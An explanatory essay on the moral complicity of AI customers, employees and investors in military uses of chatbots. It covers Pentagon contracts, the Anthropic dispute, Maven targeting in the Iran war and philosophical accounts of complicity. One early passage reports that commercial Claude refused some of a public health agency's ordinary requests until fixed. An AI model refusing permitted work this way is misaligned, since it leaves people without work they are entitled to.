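# Moral complicity of customers, employees and investors in military uses of AI

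## How AI companies supply militaries, and who stands behind them

The companies that make the best-known AI chatbots supply them to both the public and armed forces. On 31 August 2026, the US Department of Defense added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, which already offered Google's Gemini, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). By May more than 1.3 million people in the department had used the platform, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. (The department, often called the Pentagon, has had "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) Civilians who pay for the same brands, the companies' employees and their investors all have some connection to what soldiers do with the tools. The moral question is whether that connection ever makes them share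 the blame when soldiers do something wrong.

Complicity is sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. The person or body that commits the wrong, such as an army that attacks unlawfully, is the principal wrongdoer. A contributor helps, pays for or takes part in something connected to the wrong without committing it. Contributors are not automatically complicit. A baker who sells bread to a burglar contributes to the burglary only in a very weak sense, and hardly anyone would blame the baker. If the army has done nothing wrong, there is nothing to be complicit in, so a contract with an army shows only that the supplier is connected to it.

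If an army does wrong with an AI tool, the army is the principal wrongdoer and the company that supplied the tool is a contributor. Customers, employees and investors are one step further removed, because they contribute to the company.

The chain reaches so many people because the product has both civilian and military uses. An arms maker that also builds family cars builds them on separate lines, but ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Anthropic's Claude each run on general-purpose models, meaning that one AI model serves many uses. The same model can draft a cover letter, fix a program or summarise an intelligence report. Soldiers often get a tailored version. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). To illustrate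 the difference, Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A subscriber and an intelligence analyst may therefore use different versions, but most of the costly research and training behind them is probably shared.

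### The contracts

Four dates mark the main steps on the American side.

- 14 July 2025: the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the department may spend under a contract, which can be far more than it pays.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it without restrictions. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal, which put its models on the department's classified networks.
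- Late April 2026: news broke that Google had reached a classified deal too. In the same week, the Miami Herald reported, hundreds of Google employees urged the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work.
- 1 May 2026: the department announced agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, which made eight.

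A Pentagon official told reporters that some of the eight companies in the May announcement had active contracts, while others had only an agreement, with the formal contract still to come. The department did not disclose what it was paying each company, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for its work with nine AI firms tied to recent CDAO awards.

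### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic says it was the first company of its kind to deploy models on the government's classified networks and that it has supported American troops since June 2024. Its dispute with the department was over terms of use. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover.

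At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree and made two threats that seem inconsistent. The department might designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that the law defines in terms of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to serve. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. Trump issued his order on the afternoon of the deadline. About an hour later, Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk the next week.

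The government's argument will come up whenever a supplier sets limits. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a vendor that can withhold a critical tool or put conditions on access to it creates a risk, even if it means no harm. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, gave an example, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

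Part of this argument is factually wrong. Judge Lin found it undisputed that once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. Anthropic has also said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use. But a narrower version of the worry still holds. An officer who respects the contract must work within limits that a private company wrote, and the phone call, if Michael described it accurately, would have put that company on the phone in the middle of an operation.

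Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had acted under two statutes, and the courts have split. In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but stressed that the department is free to choose another supplier. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that tightly constrained models could fail during an operation, and it rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not answered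 by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were morally right, or whether the companies that accepted the department's terms were wrong to do so.

In early December 2026, eight companies have agreements for classified work and the Defense Department is phasing out Anthropic, with its replacement due to be complete by October, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The break is not total, though. Judge Lin cites news reports from the spring that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

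### What the companies allow and refuse

Most of what the public knows about the contracts comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through the suit. The article is openly hostile to the deals, but the contract language it quotes is the best evidence available.

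All four companies agreed in 2025 to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the department on its AI strategy, brief it on what their models can do and where the technology is heading, and take part in simulated crises with its staff. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats to inform the technology they develop. The department hoped this would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The military may therefore be shaping the models as well as buying them.

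The companies differ in what they say they refuse:

- Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. As of January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, and it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.
- OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses altogether until 2024. It now says that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.
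- Google used to bar its AI from surveillance and from technology meant mainly to injure people. It reversed that policy in 2025, and it did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.
- xAI did not answer either, and The Intercept reports no use that it refuses.

The lack of reported limits for Google and xAI is weak evidence that they set none. The government had not yet released their contracts for the classified networks when The Intercept published. The Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) reports that one of the companies, which it does not name, said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations. The department describes the tools of all eight companies as being for "lawful operational use".

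OpenAI's paperwork is the most detailed. An amendment dated 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. The government completely blacked out the amendment's section on "System Oversight". Two other documents contained a request that OpenAI minimise how often its models refuse military instructions. The department and OpenAI said these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision.

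Limits like these are hard to enforce or monitor from outside the military. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on the department were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military typed into Claude. OpenAI says its restrictions are in the signed agreement, but outsiders cannot read the oversight section, which might show how anyone checks compliance. The Google employees who wrote to Pichai said that because the work is classified, harmful use could happen without their knowing. Congress is not much better informed. Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote to the department in July to ask about the eight agreements and how it uses the tools. Some uses have become public anyway, including, according to press reports, picking targets in Iran.

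### Project Nimbus

AI companies also supply militaries outside the United States. Under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that dates from 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. Israel is renting storage and processing power with AI services on top, which is closer to infrastructure than to a chatbot. Google has said that the contract is for ordinary government work and is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. *Time* magazine reported in April 2024 that the defence ministry had its own entry point into Google's cloud. The *Guardian* reported in October 2025 that the contract bars the two companies from restricting how Israel uses their services, even where a use would break their normal terms. If that is accurate, Google and Amazon gave up in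 advance the power to refuse, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's position.

### Payment, work and capital

Customers fund a company's military work indirectly. A subscription fee goes into general revenue, which pays for researchers, computing and the training of the next model, and the company then offers that model, or a version of it, to the armed forces. Customers therefore cannot pay for the civilian work alone. Some customers also supply the military themselves, since defence contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government. Anthropic told the court that if the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from contractors and similar clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. Its own contract with the department was worth at most $200 million, so counting only direct military contracts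 badly understates how closely its business is connected to the military. Some ChatGPT users have joined a boycott.

Employees vary much more in how closely they are involved in military use. The OpenAI engineer who works beside officers at a combatant command is about as close to military operations as a civilian can get. A researcher who improves the general-purpose model improves every use of it, including military uses the researcher may never think about. Payroll and kitchen staff keep the company running but contribute nothing to the model. Some employees have resigned over military work, and others have acted while staying in their jobs. In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, which competes with both companies.

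An investor who buys newly issued shares gives the company money to spend on models, staff and data centres. An investor who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company, though a higher share price makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. Most shares also carry a vote. Ownership can run through several layers. The Bulletin counted some of its nine firms only because they held a large stake in a company with an award. Someone who saves through an index fund may well own part of several of these suppliers without having chosen any of them. Other investors have deliberately taken a side, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which were among a group of funds and business organisations that backed Anthropic in the Washington case.

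## Whether there is a wrong to be complicit in

Complicity requires a wrong, so anyone who accuses a ChatGPT subscriber or a Google engineer of complicity in military AI has to say which wrong they mean. If all war is wrong, a company that sells payroll software to an army is contributing to a wrong, but if the wrong is a single unlawful air strike, most of what the company sells has nothing to do with it.

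### Five possible wrongs

The broadest accusation is the pacifist one, that all war is wrong. A pacifist has to show that killing is wrong even when a country has no other way to stop an invasion. Most people do not believe this, and if it is true, the case against military AI has little to do with AI. Objectors can also sound more pacifist than they are. According to Democracy Now!, over 3,000 Google workers wrote in 2018 that "Google should not be in the business of war". That left open whether some other company should be.

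Most other accusations draw on just war theory, a long tradition of thought about when war is permissible. Just war theorists judge the decision to fight separately from the way an army fights, so a war can be just in one respect and not the other. The decision is just only if, among other things, the country has a just cause (normally defence against attack), has run out of peaceful options and can expect to do more good than harm. During the fighting, soldiers must aim only at military targets, a rule called distinction. They must also avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain. International law also requires precautions, such as checking that a building on the target list is still a military one.

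A critic who calls a particular war unjust has to show that the decision to fight it failed one of the conditions. The obvious test case is the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Within days, an independent UN fact-finding mission said that the attacks and Iran's retaliation across the region "run counter to the UN Charter", as Le Poidevin (2026) reported. The mission is not a court, and a breach of the Charter does not settle the moral question, since a defender of the war could argue that it prevented something worse. But if the war is unjust, nearly everything the military does to win it is part of the wrong. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that soldiers who fight without a just cause do wrong even when they kill only enemy soldiers. Michael Walzer, who defends the traditional view, holds that soldiers who keep the rules do no wrong, and blames the leaders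 who started the war. Walzer's view does little to clear suppliers, because they supply the state, including its leaders.

A critic who does not object to the war itself may still say that the army is fighting it unlawfully, but must point to a particular attack or pattern of attacks. Critics most often cite the bombing of a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, called it unlawful because the law forbids both direct attacks on civilian buildings and failure to take precautions. In September the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind strikes on the school and a sports facility and that these were war crimes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a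 lower standard than a criminal court would use. The same investigators accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but that would not excuse crimes by the United States.

Some uses of AI may be wrong in themselves, whatever the war. The usual examples are weapons that select targets without human judgement and the surveillance of whole populations. To show that such weapons are wrong in themselves, an objector has to explain what is wrong even when the machine hits the right target. Objecting to its mistakes is not enough, because that objection weakens as the machine improves. Amodei's stated reason for refusing autonomous warfare, that Claude was not reliable enough, is of this weaker kind. The deeper objection is that a person should decide on each killing and answer for it. Filler, in *Responsibility in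 Machine-Age Warfare*, replies that a commander who lets a weapon engage certain kinds of target within set limits has delegated the attack but is still responsible for it.

It is also unclear how much judgement a human in the loop has to exercise. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source on Lavender, a tool that at one stage listed 37,000 possible targets in Gaza. The source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and feeling like "a stamp of approval". Airwars does not link Lavender to any company that sells chatbots to the public. The connection to such companies is closer for surveillance. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) cites journalists' findings that Microsoft worked with an Israeli army unit on the mass storage of surveillance data about Palestinians.

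Finally, supplying an army without enforceable limits may itself be reckless. A company is reckless if it knows of a serious risk that its product will do unjustified harm and goes ahead without precautions it could have taken. The company is then the principal wrongdoer, even if no soldier does anything wrong, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people on the road. In a letter to Hegseth about Grok, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that xAI may not have imposed adequate safeguards, and noted that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up on Google. This is decent evidence that xAI is careless with secrets, but much weaker evidence of a risk of wrongful strikes. A supplier can also answer that the military has its own lawyers and rules, and that nobody expects a truck maker to check where the trucks go. That answer is weaker once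 the supplier has evidence that the military's checks are failing.

### What the military has done with the tools

The best-documented use is in the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir that American commanders use to find targets and plan strikes. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Computer vision, AI that recognises objects in images, puts a box around each possible target. A user picks one, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the White House put the total above 13,000 after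 38 days.

The public buys language models from OpenAI and Anthropic rather than computer vision, so for their customers the important question is what language models add to it. CSIS says that they let analysts question the system in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and work out possible courses of action. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that adding a language model, in this case Claude, makes targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by category and rank them by importance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more limited role in which Claude scans and summarises documents. Both accounts may be true, but the Pentagon has not published enough to tell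 how common each use is.

Maven also handles paperwork. One feature uses a language model to help staff check requests to share intelligence with allies against disclosure rules. But the task alone does not show whether a use contributes to targeting. Summarising ten documents about a building is office work, but it also helps with targeting if the reader is deciding whether to bomb the building.

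The evidence for xAI's part is a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that Grok was in use within Maven and had made possible "greatly increased operational efficiency". Stanley also said that Maven had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report, presents the two claims together, but they do not show that Grok helped hit those targets. If the 96 hours were the opening days of the war, the language model in Maven was probably Claude. The government also had a reason to make Grok sound important, since it submitted the statement to defend xAI's data centre against an environmental lawsuit.

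The evidence is thinner for the American raid on Caracas in January 2026, which captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the military used Claude through Palantir. Reuters could not verify the report (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026), and Anthropic told reporters it could not comment on any specific operation (Fox News, *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*). Even if the report is right, Claude's role could have been anything from planning part of the raid to translating a document.

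The military may not know the answers either. Airwars and the *Independent* asked it about a strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American officer had said at the time that machine learning helped find targets for that night's strikes. A spokesperson first said there was no sign that AI had been involved, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer meant. If that is typical, nobody will be able to trace most individual deaths to a particular model.

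### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts exceed 170. American officials have confirmed US involvement to reporters, but as of late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

The first reports mostly suggested that AI was not to blame. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists years ahead, who missed a school that satellite images or an internet search would have revealed. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive. Klare, however, describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command, which runs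 American operations in the Middle East, that the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision.

In September American media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed the strike on an Iranian primary school on poor intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarises the findings. An American analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

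Most of these accounts are consistent. People failed to update the data, and some of them relied on software to catch the mistake, though its maker says it was never meant to do that. On the current evidence, the failure to check looks like a breach of the duty of precaution, and Maven looks like part of the reason for that failure. The evidence that any general-purpose model contributed is much weaker. OpenAI announced its classified deal only the day before the strike, so its models are very unlikely to have been in Maven. A Claude subscriber has more reason to wonder whether Claude was involved, but no published account shows that it helped to select the school.

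### The case for supplying

Filler makes the most demanding moral argument for military AI. Filler argues that commanders who could use a more precise AI tool under strict limits, but choose a slower, less discriminating human process, are not blameless, because they "accept foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety". Filler is writing about commanders, but by the same reasoning a company is also responsible if it withholds a tool that would have spared civilians.

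A similar argument applies to a country's own soldiers. People who send others to fight owe them decent equipment, and adversaries will not wait to use AI. Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. So if a company refuses to supply its own country's armed forces, its product could end up being used only by the other side. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". CSIS cites an assessment that a targeting team of about 20 people, using Maven in exercises, matched a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

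Supporters also appeal to deterrence. A rival that expects a fast and accurate response may never attack, so good weapons can prevent wars. Filler reports a fear among strategists that "hesitation itself may become a strategic liability" in competition with China. Deterrence is a strong reason to equip an army that mostly waits, but it does little to justify military action against Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked.

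Another argument, from the America First Policy Institute, is that officials who answer to the public should decide how to fight. Voters have some power over these officials but cannot remove the head of an AI company. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance have both acknowledged that the Iran war probably contributed to Republican losses in November's midterm elections. The institute's argument is a good one against suppliers trying to steer operations, but it is weaker as an argument that companies ought to sell. An elected government's authority to decide on war does not entitle it to every firm's help, especially when it can buy from another vendor.

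### The case against

An opponent can accept all of this about self-defence and still object that suppliers don't choose the war. Four AI companies signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025. Within eight months the military had seized a foreign president and begun a war that UN investigators said broke the Charter, reportedly using Claude both times. A company that agrees to help defend its country has in practice agreed to help with whatever the government does next, and the government largely interprets the limit of "lawful operational use" for itself.

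Speed is the other worry. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although staff had picked many of them long before. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate and that "mistakes will be made". If there are ten times as many strikes and each is as error-prone as before, ten times as many go wrong. Defenders therefore need to show that AI makes each strike much safer, and they have little evidence that it does. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, so they don't get them. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied Somalia, where American forces introduced an early version of Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose, with no sign that AI had reduced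 it. This is weak evidence about cause, because the military keeps secret how many strikes the algorithms aided and the technology has changed a lot since. But supporters would need this kind of record to make their case, and this one counts against them.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of an "implicated subject" to argue that AI researchers help sustain a system that produces weapons, and that they gain salaries, funding and status from it, even though they control none of it. They say that implication is not blame or guilt. This makes their claim easier to defend but less useful for deciding whether a particular engineer is complicit, because it covers nearly everyone in the field.

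Despite these objections, the argument from defence seems sound for a country that is under attack or likely to be attacked. The argument that AI spares civilians could become a good one, but for now it depends on tools that militaries could ask for and mostly haven't.

### A contract with rightful and wrongful uses

Most real contracts will mix acceptable uses with wrong ones. Suppose a company has a $100 million contract with the army of a country that is lawfully defending itself. Of this, $60 million pays for managing spare parts and medical records, $30 million for analysing images of enemy positions, and $10 million for searching the phone records of the country's own citizens without warrants. Assume only the phone searches are wrong. The company could drop the searches and keep the rest of the contract.

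Dropping it would do most of the good, but the company would still support phone searches indirectly. Suppose the army used to spend $80 million on spare parts and records, and the company now does that work for $60 million. The army can spend the $20 million it saves on anything. If it spreads the saving evenly over its budget, and phone searches take up 2% of that budget, phone searches get another $400,000. That is far less than $10 million, although the amount could be much larger if phone searches are what the army most wants to expand.

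A shared product is harder to divide between rightful and wrongful uses than money is. An officer given a chatbot for spare parts can paste phone records into it, and the company won't find out if it can't see what users type. Maven manages targets and handles disclosure requests on the same platform, so a company that sells a model for one could easily end up supplying the other. A company that wants to support only the rightful uses needs to supply a separate product or have some way to check how its product is used.

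All this assumed that the wrong was one type of use. If the war itself is unjust, spare parts also belong with the wrongful uses, because they keep the bombers flying, and perhaps only the medical records do not. A pacifist would draw the line in about the same place for any war. So a company can limit its support fairly well when the wrong is a particular programme that it can refuse to serve, but hardly at all when the wrong is the war.

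### From the army back to the customer

Customers share responsibility for what an army does only if the company is an accomplice to the army and they are accomplices to the company. The philosopher Gregory Mellema calls this indirect complicity. In *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016), he also argues that an accomplice must have done something that contributes to the wrong, so using the same brand as an army would not be enough by itself.

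Anyone who alleges complicity has to establish every link in the chain, and the chain can be long. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Palantir was the third party that provided Claude to the Pentagon in the Venezuela case. A subscriber paid Anthropic, Anthropic supplied Palantir, Palantir supplied the Pentagon, and the Pentagon carried out the raid. If the raid was justified, nobody in the chain is complicit. If it was wrong but Palantir's contribution did not make Palantir complicit, the subscriber can't be complicit by way of Palantir either.

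AI companies and their customers also may not know how the military uses a model. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive alarmed the Pentagon by asking Palantir whether the military had used Anthropic's technology in the raid. Anthropic disputes that the question signalled disapproval. If the company that made the model had to ask, its subscribers could not have known at the time, though those who renewed after the press reports knew more.

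Being distant from a wrong does not in itself excuse someone. A person who pays a go-between to hire a killer is two steps from the murder but plainly guilty of it, because they know what the money is for and want the killing done. Hardly any AI subscriber pays with that knowledge and intent.

An accuser who cannot establish every link might do better to accuse the company of reckless supply. The company would then be the principal wrongdoer, and its customers would contribute to it directly. The accuser would have to prove only that the company knew the risks and sold without reasonable safeguards, not what Claude or Grok did on a particular night. The accusation would also be less serious, since customers would share responsibility for the company's recklessness rather than for a killing.

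## What makes a person complicit in what others do

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person share responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Some think the person must have contributed causally to the wrong. Others think taking part is enough, even if the wrong would have happened in the same way without that person.

An invented case helps to compare their views. Google sells an army a targeting tool that runs on its general-purpose model, Gemini. The army bombs homes with it and doesn't check who is inside, newspapers report this, and Google renews the contract. (Any other supplier would do as well.) Take it for granted that the army does wrong and that the company is complicit. That leaves four people:

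- The subscriber pays $20 a month for the chatbot and uses it to write emails.
- The grid engineer works at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on software that helps power companies balance supply and demand.
- The targeting engineer writes the part of the tool that ranks possible targets.
- The pension saver belongs to a workplace scheme whose fund bought the company's shares on the stock market.

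All four have read the newspaper reports.

### Contributing to the wrong

The account closest to the criminal law of aiding and abetting comes from Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*. They hold a person responsible for complicity on two conditions:

1. The person's act contributes causally to the principal wrongdoer's wrong, and it is neither involuntary nor accidental.
2. The person believed, or should have believed, that the principal was doing or planning wrong and that the act would contribute to it.

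Anyone who meets both conditions, even barely, needs a moral justification for what they did. They may have one, because complicity is only pro tanto wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but other reasons can outweigh it.

The second condition excuses many people. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, imagines Carla, who buys a dress from a fair-trade website. The site is a scam that resells dresses from a chain whose suppliers use child slaves. Carla's money contributes to slavery, but she becomes complicit only if she finds out and keeps buying. Similarly, a subscriber who doesn't know about the military contract, and couldn't reasonably be expected to, is not complicit. This is why all four people in the example read the news.

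*Complicity and Causality* (Gardner 2007) gives the main argument that complicity requires a contribution to the wrong. We each answer only for our own actions, so if I must answer in some way for your burglary, something I did must connect me to it. Gardner thinks only helping to bring it about could do that. He defines an accomplice as someone whose act results in the principal committing the wrong, so trying to help is not enough. Someone who lends a crowbar to a burglar is complicit if the burglar uses it, even if the burglar could have got in without it. If the crowbar is never used, the lender has only tried to be an accomplice.

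Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, describes a case that challenges this view. A villain asks local criminals for donations to hire a hitman, and hundreds of them give far more in total than the hitman charges. One donor's money lies unused at the bottom of the barrel. By Gardner's reasoning, this donor is apparently only a failed accomplice. That seems too lenient, since the donor whose banknotes the villain happened to use did the same thing.

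Lepora and Goodin can handle the case better because their condition for contributing is weaker. They count an act as a contribution if, on some realistic path that events could have taken, the wrong would have depended on it. The villain might have raised much less, and then every donation would have mattered. Katz relies partly on this idea to argue that one purchase contributes even to an overdetermined outcome, one with more causes than it needed. The drawback of the weaker condition is that very remote helpers start to count as contributors.

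### Taking part

In February 1945, Allied bombers started a firestorm in Dresden that killed thousands of civilians. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of their planes had been missing. Kutz (2010) holds in *Complicitous Accountability* that every airman is nonetheless accountable for the firestorm.

*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post by Peter Levine, sets out the Complicity Principle behind this verdict. If I intentionally take part in a wrong that others commit or a harm they cause, I am accountable for everything we do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". To take part, a person must have what Kutz calls a participatory intention. They must have roughly the same goal as the others and voluntarily do something meant as their part in reaching it. They need not want the goal. An airman who opposes the raid but flies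 because he fears a dishonourable discharge still takes part.

Levine imagines an airman who took part in a raid and says he doesn't care what happened, since he had no effect on the number of deaths. There is something wrong with him, and nobody would say that of a person who was at home in Iowa. The example brings out the appeal of the view that a person can be complicit in a harm without making a difference to it. Kutz explains the airman's complicity by saying that he put his will behind the raid.

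Dresden does not refute the causal view, though. An airman whose bombs fell on the city helped to burn it, even if other bombs would have burned it too, and this also distinguishes him from the person in Iowa. Unused help is a better test of that view. *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007), a reply to Gardner, considers someone who gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first breaks. Kutz counts this person as an accomplice, because he thinks help only has to have been capable of making a difference. He also discusses the American government lawyers who wrote memos defending harsh interrogations after 2001. He thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened without the memos, but still treats the lawyers as having abetted them.

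The difference affects real suppliers. Eight companies have agreements with the Pentagon for classified work. If the military used only one company's model in an unlawful strike, the other companies' models would be like the second set of tools. Gardner would not call those other companies complicit in the strike, but Kutz might.

Kutz's principle works less well for people who only want to make a sale. Katz imagines Bahani, who works at the only knife shop in town and sells a knife to a man he has good reason to believe is about to go on a stabbing spree. Suppose Bahani wants only the sale. He doesn't share the man's goal or see the sale as his part in it, yet he is plainly complicit. An intention to take part therefore cannot be necessary for complicity, though it may still be sufficient.

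Kutz's account works better inside organisations. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, retells two of his examples. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as household goods. Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and that will probably end up in weapons. Both might say they are only doing their own small job. Kutz replies that the job makes sense only as part of the larger project, so they must intend to take part in that project, whatever they tell themselves.

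Pauer-Studer objects that this makes complicity depend too much on psychology. Some people deceive themselves so well that they can easily keep the job and the project apart in their minds, and it would be odd if that made them less complicit.

### Filling a role

McPherson, in *The ethical basis for veganism*, calls a person complicit if they knowingly and voluntarily fill a role that somebody has to fill for a wrongful plan to work. On this account too, a person can be complicit without making a difference. A hunter who kills deer to sell needs buyers, so if the killing is wrong, buying the venison is complicity, even if another customer would have bought it.

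McPherson's *Why I am a Vegan* supports this with the case of Alice, who wants a house in a quiet neighbourhood near an elementary school. The estate agent with the best houses is a racist who shows homes in the nice neighbourhoods only to people of Alice's race. McPherson thinks it would be wrong for her to use him if she has reasonable alternatives. That seems right, even if another buyer of her race would take her place and the neighbourhood would end up the same.

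A second case is closer to the subscriber's position. The only grocer in town sells ethically produced food, and also nutritional supplements made from the bone marrow of slaves kept in the basement. McPherson says that people who would otherwise starve may buy the food but not the supplements. He concludes that people should not, as a rule, seek to gain by cooperating with the wrongful part of someone else's plan. Buying the food does not involve such cooperation.

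On this view, the subscriber is like someone who buys vegetables from a grocer who also sells supplements. The comparison is strained, however, because the chatbot and the targeting tool run on the same model. A closer comparison would be a grocer who makes both products from one crop and could not afford to plant it without the vegetable buyers.

Katz reaches the opposite verdict in a similar case. An agency gives a government money restricted to the arts, knowing that the government is carrying out ethnic cleansing elsewhere in the country. Katz thinks the agency is complicit, perhaps because the gift makes the government as a whole look more legitimate. This is convincing for the agency, and probably also for a famous university that announced a partnership with the company in the example. But a subscriber who pays $20 a month adds almost no legitimacy to the company, so McPherson's verdict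 seems better in that case.

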